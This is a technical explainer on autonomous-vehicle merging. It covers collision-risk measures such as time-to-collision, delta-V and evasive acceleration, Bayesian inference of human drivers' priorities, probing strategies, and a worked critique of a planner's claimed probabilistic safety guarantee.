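The first term is the TTC at which braking at 6 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision, and the second allows for a delay. Suppose a car the system controls is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 24 km/h. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit would be 0.77 seconds, or 3.8 metres.

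The cut-in rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that vehicle then holds its speed. It therefore doesn't cover a car that squeezes in at matching speed and then brakes. The original regulation has a separate rule for close following, which requires a headway of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h.

Required deceleration shows how hard a crash is to avoid, but not how much harm it would do. One attempt to include harm is the criticality index, which *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* calculates as

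$$\text{criticality index} = \frac{v_F^2}{\text{TTC}}$$

For a driver at 30 m/s with a TTC of 2 seconds, the index is 450 whether the closing speed is 2 m/s or 20 m/s, because the formula uses the follower's own speed. But the force of a rear-end impact depends mainly on the closing speed and the vehicles' masses.

Crash researchers usually measure severity by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during impact. If two vehicles of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide and stay together, the first has

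$$\Delta V_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed at contact. In the close-following example, two equally heavy cars would each have a delta-V of 3 m/s. A car that hit a truck ten times its mass at the same closing speed would have a delta-V of about 5.5 m/s. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, extend the measure to near misses by combining how close a crash was with the delta-V it would have caused. They say that it needs further validation.

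### Vehicles beside and behind

In a forced merge, the two vehicles often start side by side, so the human's $h$ doesn't yet account for the ramp car. If the ramp car drifts sideways towards the human's car at 1 m/s from 1.5 metres away, they will touch in 1.5 seconds, while $h$ may be 1.

Two-dimensional TTC covers this case by making two calculations and taking the lower result:

$$\text{two-dimensional TTC} = \min\left(\frac{d}{\Delta v},\ \frac{d_{\text{side}}}{\Delta v_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

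The time until the lengthways gap closes counts only if the vehicles would overlap sideways at that moment, and the time until the sideways gap closes counts only if they would overlap lengthways. Without these conditions, the measure would predict a crash with every slower vehicle ahead in the next lane.

The formula, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction. They nearly do during a gradual lane change but not at an intersection or roundabout, so the formula is unreliable for vehicles whose paths cross. A truck's cab and trailer can also point in different directions. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* corrects for each vehicle's heading and treats the cab and trailer separately.

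Its designers simulated 30 cut-ins in which a truck moved into the path of a car. The new version identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the older formula. In one sideswipe, ordinary TTC initially predicted a collision but stopped about a second after the truck began to move over, even though the trailer later hit the car. Because all 30 simulations were designed to end in a crash, they couldn't show how often the new version would predict a crash that didn't happen.

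$h$ also ignores the vehicle behind. A human who brakes hard to let the ramp car in may have a tailgater 9 metres back. The calculation for the leader's emergency stop then applies, with the human as the leader and the tailgater as the follower. A modelled driver that ignores the rear gap would brake as readily in front of a tailgater as on an empty road. Including headway to the vehicle behind, as Huang and colleagues' learned reward does, would account for this danger. However, the driver in front can't set that headway, and can only brake more gently or change lanes.

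Danger can pass down a line of vehicles in this way. Hutchinson describes an analysis by Davis and Swenson of three freeway collisions on video. In each, they judged that a driver ahead of the two colliding vehicles had helped cause the crash by following too closely for that driver's reaction time. The driver then had to brake harder than would otherwise have been necessary, which left the drivers behind with less time. A TTC calculated for one pair of vehicles would miss this contribution, because the driver who made it didn't hit anything.

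### The least effort needed to avoid a crash

Braking is not the only way to avoid a crash, and a measure that considers only braking can overstate the danger. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, propose a measure that considers every direction. Their program predicts the two vehicles' paths, assuming that each holds its speed and either goes straight or keeps turning at its current rate. It then looks for the smallest constant acceleration of one vehicle relative to the other, in any direction, that would keep them apart:

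$$\text{evasive acceleration} = \min_{\mathbf{a}} |\mathbf{a}| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{r}_0(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}s^2 \ \text{never enters the collision zone}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_0(s)$ is one vehicle's predicted position relative to the other after $s$ seconds, and the collision zone is the set of relative positions in which they overlap. The result doesn't depend on which driver acts or how the two drivers share the effort.

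Evasive acceleration falls once a driver acts effectively, while TTC may keep falling after the danger has passed. In a merge at an intersection, evasive acceleration peaked at 1.21 m/s² and began to drop once one driver had braked enough to yield. It was only 0.07 m/s² by the time two-dimensional TTC reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds. TTC then jumped to infinity when the predicted paths no longer met. A driver model that used TTC would penalise the yielding driver most when the conflict was almost over.

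Cheng and colleagues tested the measure on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 conflicts that ended safely, recorded in Germany, China and the United States. They set the alarm thresholds so that each measure raised an alarm in the same share of safe conflicts. The table shows the median warning time before a crash, in seconds, counting only alarms that stayed on until just before impact.

| Measure | 10% of safe conflicts trigger it | 1% of safe conflicts trigger it |
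|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| TTC | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 | 0.3 |

On highways, an alarm triggered by 10% of safe conflicts would go off about every 11 minutes. The stricter setting leaves 1.2 seconds, roughly what a person needs to respond, so it would suit automatic braking better than a driver warning.

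The two-dimensional measures have an advantage in this test because the encounters included crossing traffic and pedestrians, where ordinary TTC often doesn't apply. The crashes were reconstructed while the safe conflicts were recorded, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from how researchers obtained the data. Cheng and colleagues also chose the safe conflicts partly by TTC, keeping only encounters in which some version of it fell to 5 seconds or less, so steady tailgating would never have entered the comparison.

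Evasive acceleration wouldn't detect steady tailgating anyway, because two vehicles that hold the same speed never meet, so the acceleration needed to keep them apart is zero. The table below, which is not from Cheng and colleagues, applies the measures to three situations in which the human drives at 30 m/s. It assumes straight paths, cars 1.8 metres wide and directly in line, and the same settings as before for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

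| Measure | Car merges at 20 m/s, 20 m ahead | Car merges at 30 m/s, 9 m ahead | Stopped queue, 93 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 2.0 s | infinite | 3.1 s |
| $h$ | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Headway | 0.67 s | 0.30 s | 3.1 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 0 | 4.8 m/s² |
| Evasive acceleration | 0.9 m/s² | 0 | 0.4 m/s² |
| Minimum gap under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 91 m | 60 m | 116 m |

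Evasive acceleration is low for the stopped queue because a driver with 3.1 seconds to spare could easily steer around a single car, but on a real highway the queue might fill every lane. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats evasion in all directions as equally easy, ignores the layout of the road and considers only two vehicles at a time. The measure also doesn't include severity.

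### Between the moments scored

Any of these measures can miss a danger that comes and goes between calculations. In their October paper, Li and colleagues score $h$ only at the end of each half-second segment. This matters little at constant speeds but much more when a vehicle brakes. In the close-following example, $h$ falls from 0.91 to 0.29 between 0.5 and 1 second. If a leader brakes briefly and then speeds up, TTC could dip and recover within one segment without affecting the score, unless the vehicles touch.

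Scoring the lowest $h$ in each segment would catch the dip:

$$h_{\text{segment}} = \min_{t \,\in\, \text{segment}} h(t)$$

But one bad speed measurement could then determine the score for the whole segment. Time-integrated TTC is less sensitive to a single error, though the modeller has to choose a threshold for it.

### Road surface and sight

If the leader makes an emergency stop on a wet road, poor grip lengthens both vehicles' braking distances, so the required headway is still the follower's reaction time. For the same reason, Hutchinson argues, better brakes or a better road surface would not prevent crashes caused by following too closely.

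Grip matters much more when the vehicle ahead is slow or stationary. A driver approaching a stopped queue needs a TTC of at least

$$\frac{v}{2b} + t_R$$

At 30 m/s with a reaction time of 1 second, this is 3.5 seconds if the car can brake at 6 m/s² and 6 seconds if it can brake at only 3 m/s². In either case, $h$ reaches its maximum at 3 seconds. Formulas that contain a braking rate are easy to adjust for rain. For instance, halving both rates in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety raises the minimum gap between two vehicles at 30 m/s from 60 to 89 metres. But the car needs an estimate of how slippery the road is before it brakes, and a human driver may expect a different braking rate.

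None of these formulas includes what the driver can see beyond the vehicle ahead. In the close-following example, a human who saw brake lights further up the road 0.7 seconds before the leader braked would begin braking only 0.3 seconds after the leader, and 9 metres would be just enough. Behind a tall vehicle that hid those lights, the same gap would lead to a crash. People don't seem to allow for a blocked view, since Hutchinson cites a study by Sayer and colleagues in which drivers left smaller gaps behind vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles than behind cars. A modeller could represent a blocked view by giving the driver a longer reaction time, but the driver in Li and colleagues' model has no reaction time.

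## How does an autonomous vehicle infer what a driver cares about?

A merging vehicle can infer a human driver's weights and social value orientation only from how that driver's car moves. Li and colleagues estimate both with a Bayesian filter, which starts with a list of possible explanations and adjusts the probability of each after every observation.

### Twenty-two possible drivers

Each explanation on the list is one of 22 kinds of driver. Egoistic, prosocial and competitive drivers can each have any of seven sets of weights, which makes 21 kinds. A set can put all the weight on one of three things (safety consciousness, progress or effort), split it evenly between two of them, or split it evenly among all three. The 22nd kind is the altruistic driver, whose own weights have no effect.

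A real driver's weights can fall between those on the list. In their September paper, Li and colleagues reproduced a truck's recorded merge using a modelled driver with two-thirds of the weight on progress and one-third on effort. That combination isn't on the list, so the filter could only have approximated it.

The filter starts by giving all 22 kinds the same probability, about 4.5%. Altruism is therefore unlikely at first, because only one kind is altruistic, while each of the other three orientations has seven kinds and a combined probability of about 32%.

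After each observation, the filter multiplies the probability of each kind of driver by a likelihood $L$, which is how probable the observed movement would be for that kind. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\sigma, w) = \frac{L(\sigma, w)\,P_{\text{old}}(\sigma, w)}{\sum_{\sigma', w'} L(\sigma', w')\,P_{\text{old}}(\sigma', w')}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the orientation and $w$ the weights. The car can't see which trajectory the driver has chosen, only where the driver's vehicle went, so the likelihood adds up all the trajectories $\gamma$ that could have produced the movement:

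$$L(\sigma, w) = \sum_{\gamma} P(\gamma \mid \sigma, w)\; p(\text{observed movement} \mid \gamma)$$

The first factor is the softmax probability that this kind of driver would choose the trajectory. The second accounts for any mismatch between the trajectory and the observed movement, which Li and colleagues treat as random error with a bell-shaped distribution.

A short list of actions can make this second factor uninformative. The September paper has only five actions: hold speed, accelerate, brake (always at 6 m/s²), move left and move right. If a human brakes at 3 m/s² for a second, their speed ends up halfway between the predictions for holding speed and for braking. If those were the only two actions, the movement would be equally likely for every kind of driver, so observing it wouldn't change the filter's estimate. The October paper's larger set of trajectories has more varied speed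 profiles, which should make such ties less common.

### What one braking action reveals

A simplified version of the slow merge shows how the update works. The autonomous car is 20 metres ahead of the human, who is closing at 10 m/s. Suppose the human is one of two types of driver, both egoistic. One puts all the weight on safety consciousness, $w = [1,0,0]$, and the other puts it all on effort, $w = [0,0,1]$. Each looks one second ahead and either holds speed or brakes at 6 m/s², and the car measures the result without error.

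In the September paper's equations, each vehicle moves at its old speed for the whole step before its speed changes, so the gap shrinks to 10 metres even if the human brakes. The effort score of 0.5 for braking is an assumption.

| | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after one second | 10 m | 10 m |
| Closing speed after one second | 10 m/s | 4 m/s |
| TTC | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
| $h$ | 0.29 | 0.82 |
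| Effort score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the safety-only driver does this | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Chance that the effort-only driver does this | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the human brakes, the probability that they are the safety-only driver rises from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.631}{0.5 \times 0.631 + 0.5 \times 0.378} = 0.63$$

After two seconds of braking, the human is slower than the car ahead, and the probability that they are the safety-only driver is 0.74. A third equally informative braking action would raise it to about 0.82, but this encounter has only two. If the human now sensibly stops braking, the probability falls to 0.69. The gap is growing, so $h$ is 1 whatever the human does (if the model treats this as an infinite TTC). The safety-only driver is then as likely to keep braking as to stop braking, while the effort-only driver prefers to stop braking.

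Slow reactions also distort the filter's estimate. A human who takes a second to respond holds their speed during the first step, which lowers the estimated probability that they are the safety-only driver from 0.50 to 0.37, no matter how much they care about safety.

### Why the evidence is weak

The example above and the calculations below apply the published formulas to simple cases. They are not results from the papers by Li and colleagues.

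Each step's reward has a range of only 1, so the softmax rule can make one action at most 2.7 times as likely as another based on a single step's reward. Even a driver with the strongest possible preference between two actions would choose the worse one 27% of the time. In the example, the first braking action raises the predicted chance that the human brakes again from 50% to only 54%. Even if the car knew for certain that the human was the safety-only driver, it would predict only a 63% chance of braking again.

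Longer horizons allow larger differences, but the result then depends on how often the model adds up the rewards. Suppose a driver who cares only about minimizing effort considers braking for two seconds. If a step lasts two seconds, as in some of the September tests, braking lowers the total reward by 0.5, and holding speed is 1.6 times as likely as braking. With the half-second segments of the October paper, the same braking lowers the total by 0.5 four times, and holding speed is 7.4 times as likely before discounting, even though the driver's preferences are the same.

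Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise the probability after one braking action from 0.63 to 0.99. A designer can't tell from a driver's choices alone whether the rewards should be larger or the choices less random. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, notes that rescaling a reward can have the same effect on choices as changing how random they are. Li and colleagues' weights describe only what a driver cares about, so in their model two drivers with the same priorities are also equally consistent.

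The filter has a different problem on an open road, where TTC stays above 3 seconds and $h$ never changes. The model predicts that an egoistic driver who cares only about $h$ will pick at random among the actions that avoid a collision. With five safe actions, the driver has a 20% chance each of holding speed and of braking needlessly at 6 m/s².

If every other action has an effort score of 0.5, an effort-only driver has a 29% chance of holding speed. Each second of steady driving is therefore evidence that the driver is effort-only. If the two driver models are equally likely at first, ten seconds of steady driving raises the probability of the effort-only model to 98%. However, a real person who cared about safety would drive steadily too.

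The full list of 22 includes more plausible cautious drivers, such as an egoist who values safety and effort equally. But after the same ten seconds, that driver would still be one-sixth as likely as the effort-only driver. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on safety reduces the weight on effort, and on an open road this only makes the modelled driver more erratic. When a merge begins, the filter could therefore assign a high probability to a calm, careful driver not reacting to a short TTC.

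### The filter in simulated merges

The September paper tests the filter in a simulated merge among four human-driven vehicles, all with egoistic drivers. Three drivers cared only about effort and held their speed. The fourth, in vehicle 2, cared only about safety consciousness and moved to the inner lane. Li and colleagues report results for three of the vehicles after one second. The true parameters were among the most probable for each, but others were just as likely. For vehicle 2, most of the most probable parameters emphasised progress and TTC, presumably because a driver in a hurry might also change lanes to get around slower traffic.

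An older filter by Liu and colleagues did worse in the same traffic. They considered only two explanations for each driver: a "leader", who intends to go first, and a "follower", who intends to yield. They also assumed that drivers on the highway stay in lane. When vehicle 2 changed lanes, neither explanation fitted better than the other, so both stayed at 50%. The car using this filter slowed down and merged behind vehicle 1, while the car with the longer list of explanations passed vehicle 1 and took the space vehicle 2 had left.

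In the October paper's example, the autonomous car meets a single altruistic driver. For the first second, the car has not yet determined whether the human will yield, so it slows and starts to merge behind them. The human notices and slows too, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into the encounter. The filter correctly identifies the driver as altruistic, and the car then speeds up and merges ahead of the human instead, between 2 and 5.5 seconds.

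Li and colleagues describe the tentative merge as a way to test the driver's intention, but the information it gave was a lucky by-product. The planner's reward contains only progress and collisions, and each plan assumes that the car's beliefs will stay the same for the next six seconds, so what the merge might reveal had no effect on the planner's choice.

The simulated humans in both examples follow the same reward model that the filter assumes, so the examples show that the filter can help when the model is right, but not that real drivers have such weights.

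### One action, several motives

A human driver who slows down for a merging car may want a longer TTC or may want to help. If slowing down raises the merging car's reward by 0.6, an altruistic driver would slow down 65% of the time, compared with 63% for the safety-only driver in the worked example. After one braking action, a filter that started with equal probabilities for the altruistic, safety-only and effort-only drivers would put them at 39%, 38% and 23%, so the braking is evidence against the effort-only driver but barely distinguishes the other two.

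The difference matters if the planner compares several ways to merge. If a car merges at the same speed as the traffic, TTC is infinite, so a driver who cares only about TTC has no reason to make room for it, but an altruistic driver still might.

Observing a driver for longer can't always settle what they care about. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a quantity that depends on the current situation. Suppose a driver received a bonus whenever their TTC score improved and an equal penalty whenever it fell. With suitable discounting over a long enough drive, the bonuses and penalties would cancel except for a constant fixed by the starting position. The driver would behave as before, so no observer could detect the extra reward.

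*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the learning methods as different principles for choosing one reward from the many that fit the observed behavior. Li and colleagues limit the choice in advance to 22 rewards. This makes the filter's problem manageable, but a belief near 100% in one reward means only that it fits much better than the other 21.

The model may also leave out the true reason for an action. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can then treat a person's beliefs or constraints as preferences. A likely example is the merge described earlier, in which *SocialTraj* inferred strong altruism from a car that stayed slow. The car was already travelling at about 7 m/s when the estimate began, and the method first inferred self-interest from this speed. The car sped up once the road ahead had cleared. The driver may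 have been making room, or may just have been stuck in traffic.

Some measures of orientation make this confusion almost inevitable. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, point out that drivers can announce a merge with a turn signal but have no equally clear signal for yielding. To detect yielding, they calculate the human's orientation as the angle whose tangent is the autonomous car's forward movement divided by the human's. Two cars at the same speed give 45°, which counts as prosocial. A human driving at 20 m/s beside an autonomous car at 30 m/s gets 56°, even if they haven't noticed the other car. The angle measures relative speed, which their program already uses as a separate input.

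*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single scale of orientation also doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about anyone's safety, including their own. Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating personal weights as well, so a driver they classify as an egoist can value progress and ignore TTC. *SocialDriveGen* further argues that a driver can't be altruistic about another driver's destination, because it is usually unknown. This is less of a problem on a ramp that is about to end, where everyone can see that the car has to merge.

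### Acting in order to find out

A car can get better evidence about what a driver cares about by acting in a way that different kinds of driver would respond to differently. People already do this when they inch forward during a merge to see whether anyone yields, according to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026). In planning, choosing actions partly for what they will reveal is called dual control.

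In a simulated merge in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car speeds up briefly after 0.6 seconds to probe how the other driver responds. The driver yields, the car's belief quickly shifts towards the driver being cautious, and the car merges in front. With planners that don't probe, the car merges behind the same driver. Probing takes more computation, but the car needs it for only 8.6% of the process and uses a simpler planner for the rest.

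*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) reports a similar result with two possible drivers, one cautious and one aggressive. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) adds the problem of finding out which driver will yield. In one trial, the autonomous car starts behind several others and has to draw level with them to find the only one that will. The method ran ten times a second on small-scale cars.

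Probing also makes the driver's motives less important. If the car edges over and the human driver slows down, the planner has the response it needs, whether the driver was being kind or careful. However, the car must probe gently enough that it can back out if the driver doesn't respond.

A planner that values information also needs to know when to stop looking for it. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, describe a driver by a single number and track the variance of the car's estimate. They convert the variance to a score called clarity:

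$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

The planner incurs a penalty equal to one minus the clarity, and it must also keep an extra safety margin proportional to the variance. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the extra margin shrinks to a quarter of its size. As the variance falls, the car has less reason to probe and more freedom to merge, without a separate rule for switching between the two.

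Wang and colleagues tested the planner without these features in 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings. A version that treated its best estimate of the driver as certain crashed in 5.6% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the full planner. A version with a fixed safety margin crashed in 0.5%, but took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6 and succeeded less often. This is good evidence that a planner should track its uncertainty about the driver, at least when its model of people is roughly right.

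Clarity measures how confident the estimate is, not how accurate it is. Wang and colleagues' mathematical guarantees depend on the assumption that the variance reflects the true error. After ten seconds of steady driving, the filter's estimate in the earlier example would have very high clarity but could be wrong, and a planner that relaxed its safety margin in response would be taking an undetected risk.

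Mustafa and colleagues criticise dual control for relying on simple driver models that miss much of how people behave. Their planner uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic instead of a list of traits. For each path the car might take, the network generates several possible responses from the surrounding vehicles, based on how all the vehicles have moved so far. This can capture behaviour that no combination of TTC, progress and effort would produce, but it doesn't give an engineer a weight for each of these to check.

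### Drivers who change

The filter treats a driver's weights as fixed, so old evidence counts as much as new. Suppose the human has driven steadily for ten seconds and the probability of the effort-only driver has reached 98%. The safety-only driver would become more likely only after eight braking actions like the one in the worked example, which would take longer than any merge.

Liu and colleagues' 2021 filter could avoid this problem because its general formula included a probability that a driver would switch between leader and follower at each step, but they set it to zero. If the example included a 5% chance of switching every second, the probability of the effort-only driver would reach only 89% after the ten steady seconds, and three braking actions would then be enough to reverse the belief.

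Recent papers disagree on whether drivers have lasting traits. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes that driving style is fixed and unaffected by surroundings. *SocialTraj* assumes that a driver's orientation is stable during a short interaction, although its estimate for the slow car changed. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) assumes that a driver's mental state changes and estimates it from a sliding window of recent observations. It models a person taking back control of their own car, but the same approach could be applied to a driver in the next lane.

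*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) goes furthest and estimates a separate set of weights for a single instant, because dangerous driving may come from a momentary lapse. This suits explaining an event afterwards, but a planner that used only a single instant would have to infer the weights from the latest movement alone. In the worked example, a single hard braking action raises the probability of the safety-only driver no higher than 0.63.

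## How does the vehicle plan a merge from these predictions?

In Li and colleagues' October paper, the car decides when to pull out by converting the filter's probabilities about what the driver in the next lane values, such as a long TTC, into predicted movements. It then checks its possible paths against those movements and picks the path with the best expected result.

### One planning cycle

The car begins each cycle with up to 225 possible trajectories of its own. Each is six seconds long, and they combine speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes in different ways. The planner discards any that leave the road, then works through five steps:

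1. It updates the probability of each of the 22 kinds of driver for every neighbouring vehicle.
2. It predicts how likely each neighbour is to take each of the neighbour's own trajectories.
3. It compares the car's trajectories with those of one neighbour at a time. For each half-second segment, it adds up the probabilities of the neighbour's trajectories that would lead to contact.
4. If the total for a segment is above 0.5, it removes every trajectory that contains that segment.
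5. It scores the remaining trajectories and chooses the one with the highest score.

The car follows the chosen trajectory for half a second before the next cycle begins. In tests in the Carla driving simulator, a separate controller adjusted the steering and throttle 20 times a second to keep the car on its trajectory.

The prediction in the second step is an average over the 22 kinds of driver, weighted by how likely each kind is:

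$$P_i(\gamma) = \sum_{\sigma, w} P(\gamma \mid \sigma, w)\,P_i(\sigma, w)$$

If neighbour $i$ is equally likely to be a driver who brakes 63% of the time or one who brakes 38% of the time, the planner predicts a 50% chance of braking.

The chance of contact with neighbour $i$ in segment $n$ is then

$$p_{i,n} = \sum_{\gamma} P_i(\gamma)\,c_n(\gamma_0, \gamma)$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the car's own trajectory and $c_n$ is 1 if the two trajectories touch in that segment and 0 if they don't. The car's reward for a segment is its progress $\tau$ if there is no contact and zero if there is. Its progress depends only on its own movement, so the expected score of a trajectory with $M$ neighbours simplifies to

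$$Q_0 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{n} \lambda^n\,\tau_n\,(1 - p_{i,n})$$

where $\lambda$ is the discount factor.

The fourth step saves time because the 225 trajectories form a tree, in which many share the same opening segments and branch later. If a highway vehicle is close behind the space the car would move into, all the ordinary lane changes may begin with the same dangerous segment, and the planner can drop them together. Li and colleagues intend to check the nearest vehicles first because these are the most likely to rule out trajectories. Their printed algorithm sorts vehicles in descending order of distance, which would put the farthest first, but the order affects only the computing time.

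### A neural network in place of the driver model

Predicting even one driver exactly takes a lot of computing. The driver model scores each of the driver's 225 trajectories against every trajectory a neighbour could take. That makes 50,625 pairs for each neighbour, or about 600,000 comparisons of half-second segments. The car would have to do this for every driver around it in each cycle.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the 225 probabilities directly. For each vehicle, the network takes seven numbers: the positions of its front and rear along the road, its sideways position, its speed and its driver's three weights. The network uses attention, which calculates how relevant each vehicle is to each of the others and mixes their data accordingly. It then combines the driver's data with the neighbours' data using the same coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$,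 that represent social value orientation in the reward. It can handle up to eight neighbours per driver.

To create the dataset, Li and colleagues picked random moments from High-D, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and chose a vehicle in each. They gave its driver an orientation and a set of weights, then used the driver model to calculate the 225 probabilities. This produced 183,679 examples. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Training took seven hours on an ordinary computer.

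The recordings supplied only the traffic situations. The driver model generated the answers the network was trained to predict, so the network learned to imitate the model rather than the people in the recordings. If the model predicts that a driver will sometimes drive through another car, a perfectly trained network will predict that too.

Training minimises a slightly modified version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

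$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m=1}^{225} \pi_m\left[\log(\pi_m + \epsilon) - \log(\hat\pi_m + \epsilon)\right]$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the driver model's probability for trajectory $m$, $\hat\pi_m$ is the network's, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It was below 0.4 in most test cases, which Li and colleagues consider good.

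A loss of that size could still matter for safety. Suppose the driver model puts 60% of the probability on trajectories that would hit the car, and the network puts only 30% on them but is otherwise correct. The loss is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} = 0.19$$

This is less than half of 0.4, yet the planner would remove the merge if it used the driver model and keep it if it used the network. The test results don't show that the network makes this mistake, but a low average loss can't rule it out. Directly comparing the two predicted chances of contact would be a more useful test.

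### Where safety consciousness enters

The car's own reward contains no safety-consciousness term, so $h$ affects the plan only by changing the car's predictions of what other drivers will do.

Suppose a human driver at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind a truck going 20 m/s. The human looks one second ahead and can hold speed, brake at 6 m/s² or move to a clear lane. As before, assume that braking and changing lanes each have an effort score of 0.5. The table shows the results of the softmax rule for two egoistic drivers, one who cares only about safety consciousness and one who cares only about effort.

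| | Hold speed | Brake | Change lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ after one second | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Effort score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance for the safety-only driver | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| Chance for the effort-only driver | 45% | 27% | 27% |

The car on the ramp evaluates a merge that would cause contact only if the human driver stays in the lane at the same speed. The predicted chance of contact is 21% with the safety-only driver model and 45% with the effort-only model.

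Whether the car merges also depends on how much progress it would make. In the September paper, Li and colleagues define the merging car's progress as a weighted sum of how far it has travelled towards a goal beyond the end of the ramp and how close it is to the centre of the highway lane. With equal weights, a car that is 80% of the way to the goal and centred in the highway lane scores 0.9, while a car equally far along that has moved only 0.7 metres sideways from the centre of the ramp scores 0.5.

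If merging scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0.5 with no risk, the expected reward for merging is 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71 with the safety-only driver and 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.49 with the effort-only driver. The car therefore merges with the safety-only driver and waits with the effort-only driver. The driver's weight on $h$ changes the car's choice, even though the car's own reward doesn't include it.

The car followed this pattern in the September simulation described earlier, when it merged into the space left by a driver who cared only about safety.

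In both examples, the driver makes room without meaning to. In the first, the driver brakes or changes lanes only to get away from the truck.

### A plan with a 40% chance of a collision

If the car in the first example assigned equal probability to the two drivers, it would predict a 33% chance of contact. The expected reward for merging would be 0.60, so the car would still merge, although few human drivers would take that risk to avoid a short wait.

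At a 40% chance of contact, the merge scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which still beats the safe alternative at 0.50. The limit of 0.5 doesn't remove it. The car would start to prefer waiting only when the chance of contact rose above

$$1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} = 44\%$$

In a one-step choice with one neighbour, the limit changes the decision only if the risky option offers more than twice as much progress as the safe one.

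The planner accepts more risk when the plan is longer, because contact lowers the score only in the segments where the vehicles overlap. Suppose the risky trajectory has a progress of 0.9 in all twelve segments and a 40% chance of contact in two of them. Without discounting, it scores 10.1. A safe trajectory would need an average progress of 0.84 to match it, so an average gain of 0.06 in progress per segment offsets a 40% chance of a crash.

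Additional neighbours further reduce the effect of a likely collision on the score, because the score is an average over all neighbours. If the car has four neighbours and is certain to hit one, a one-step trajectory with a progress of 0.9 still scores 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.68. The planner would choose this over the safe option, which scores 0.50, if the limit didn't rule it out. In busy traffic, the planner therefore relies mainly on the limit to avoid collisions.

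Li and colleagues write that their tree search "offers a probabilistic safety guarantee". The guarantee is that the predicted chance of contact with any one neighbour is at most 50% in each half-second segment of the chosen plan. The total risk can be much higher. If a driver has a 40% chance of speeding up and hitting the car in the fourth segment, and a 40% chance of instead holding speed and hitting it in the sixth, the plan passes every check despite an 80% chance of a collision. A plan also passes if two neighbours each have an independent 40% chance of hitting the car, which gives a combined risk of 64%.

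The guarantee also depends on the predictions being right. The algorithm has no step for when every trajectory fails, which could happen near the end of a ramp beside a dense line of traffic.

The planner is less risky than these figures suggest. In the September paper, a collision means that two boxes overlap, and each box is somewhat larger than the vehicle inside it, so some predicted collisions would be near misses on the road.

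The car also follows only the first half-second of each plan before replanning. A 40% chance of contact four seconds ahead may fall to almost nothing once the other driver brakes, and if it rises, the car can usually still back out. But the planner applies the same limit on the chance of contact to the next half-second, when it is too late to back out. A limit that was strict for the first second or two and looser after that would suit replanning better.

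### A stricter limit, or more than progress in the reward

Lowering the limit to 10% would rule out the merge with a 40% chance of contact, and the car would wait. It would also rule out many merges that are safe in practice, because the softmax rule makes even sensible drivers look erratic. In the earlier slow merge, where the human could brake or drive through the car, the model predicted a 13% chance of a crash for an ordinary driver with equal weights. A 10% limit would forbid that merge, even though almost any real driver would brake. To use a strict limit, a designer would first have to make the predicted drivers more consistent, for instance by scaling up their rewards.

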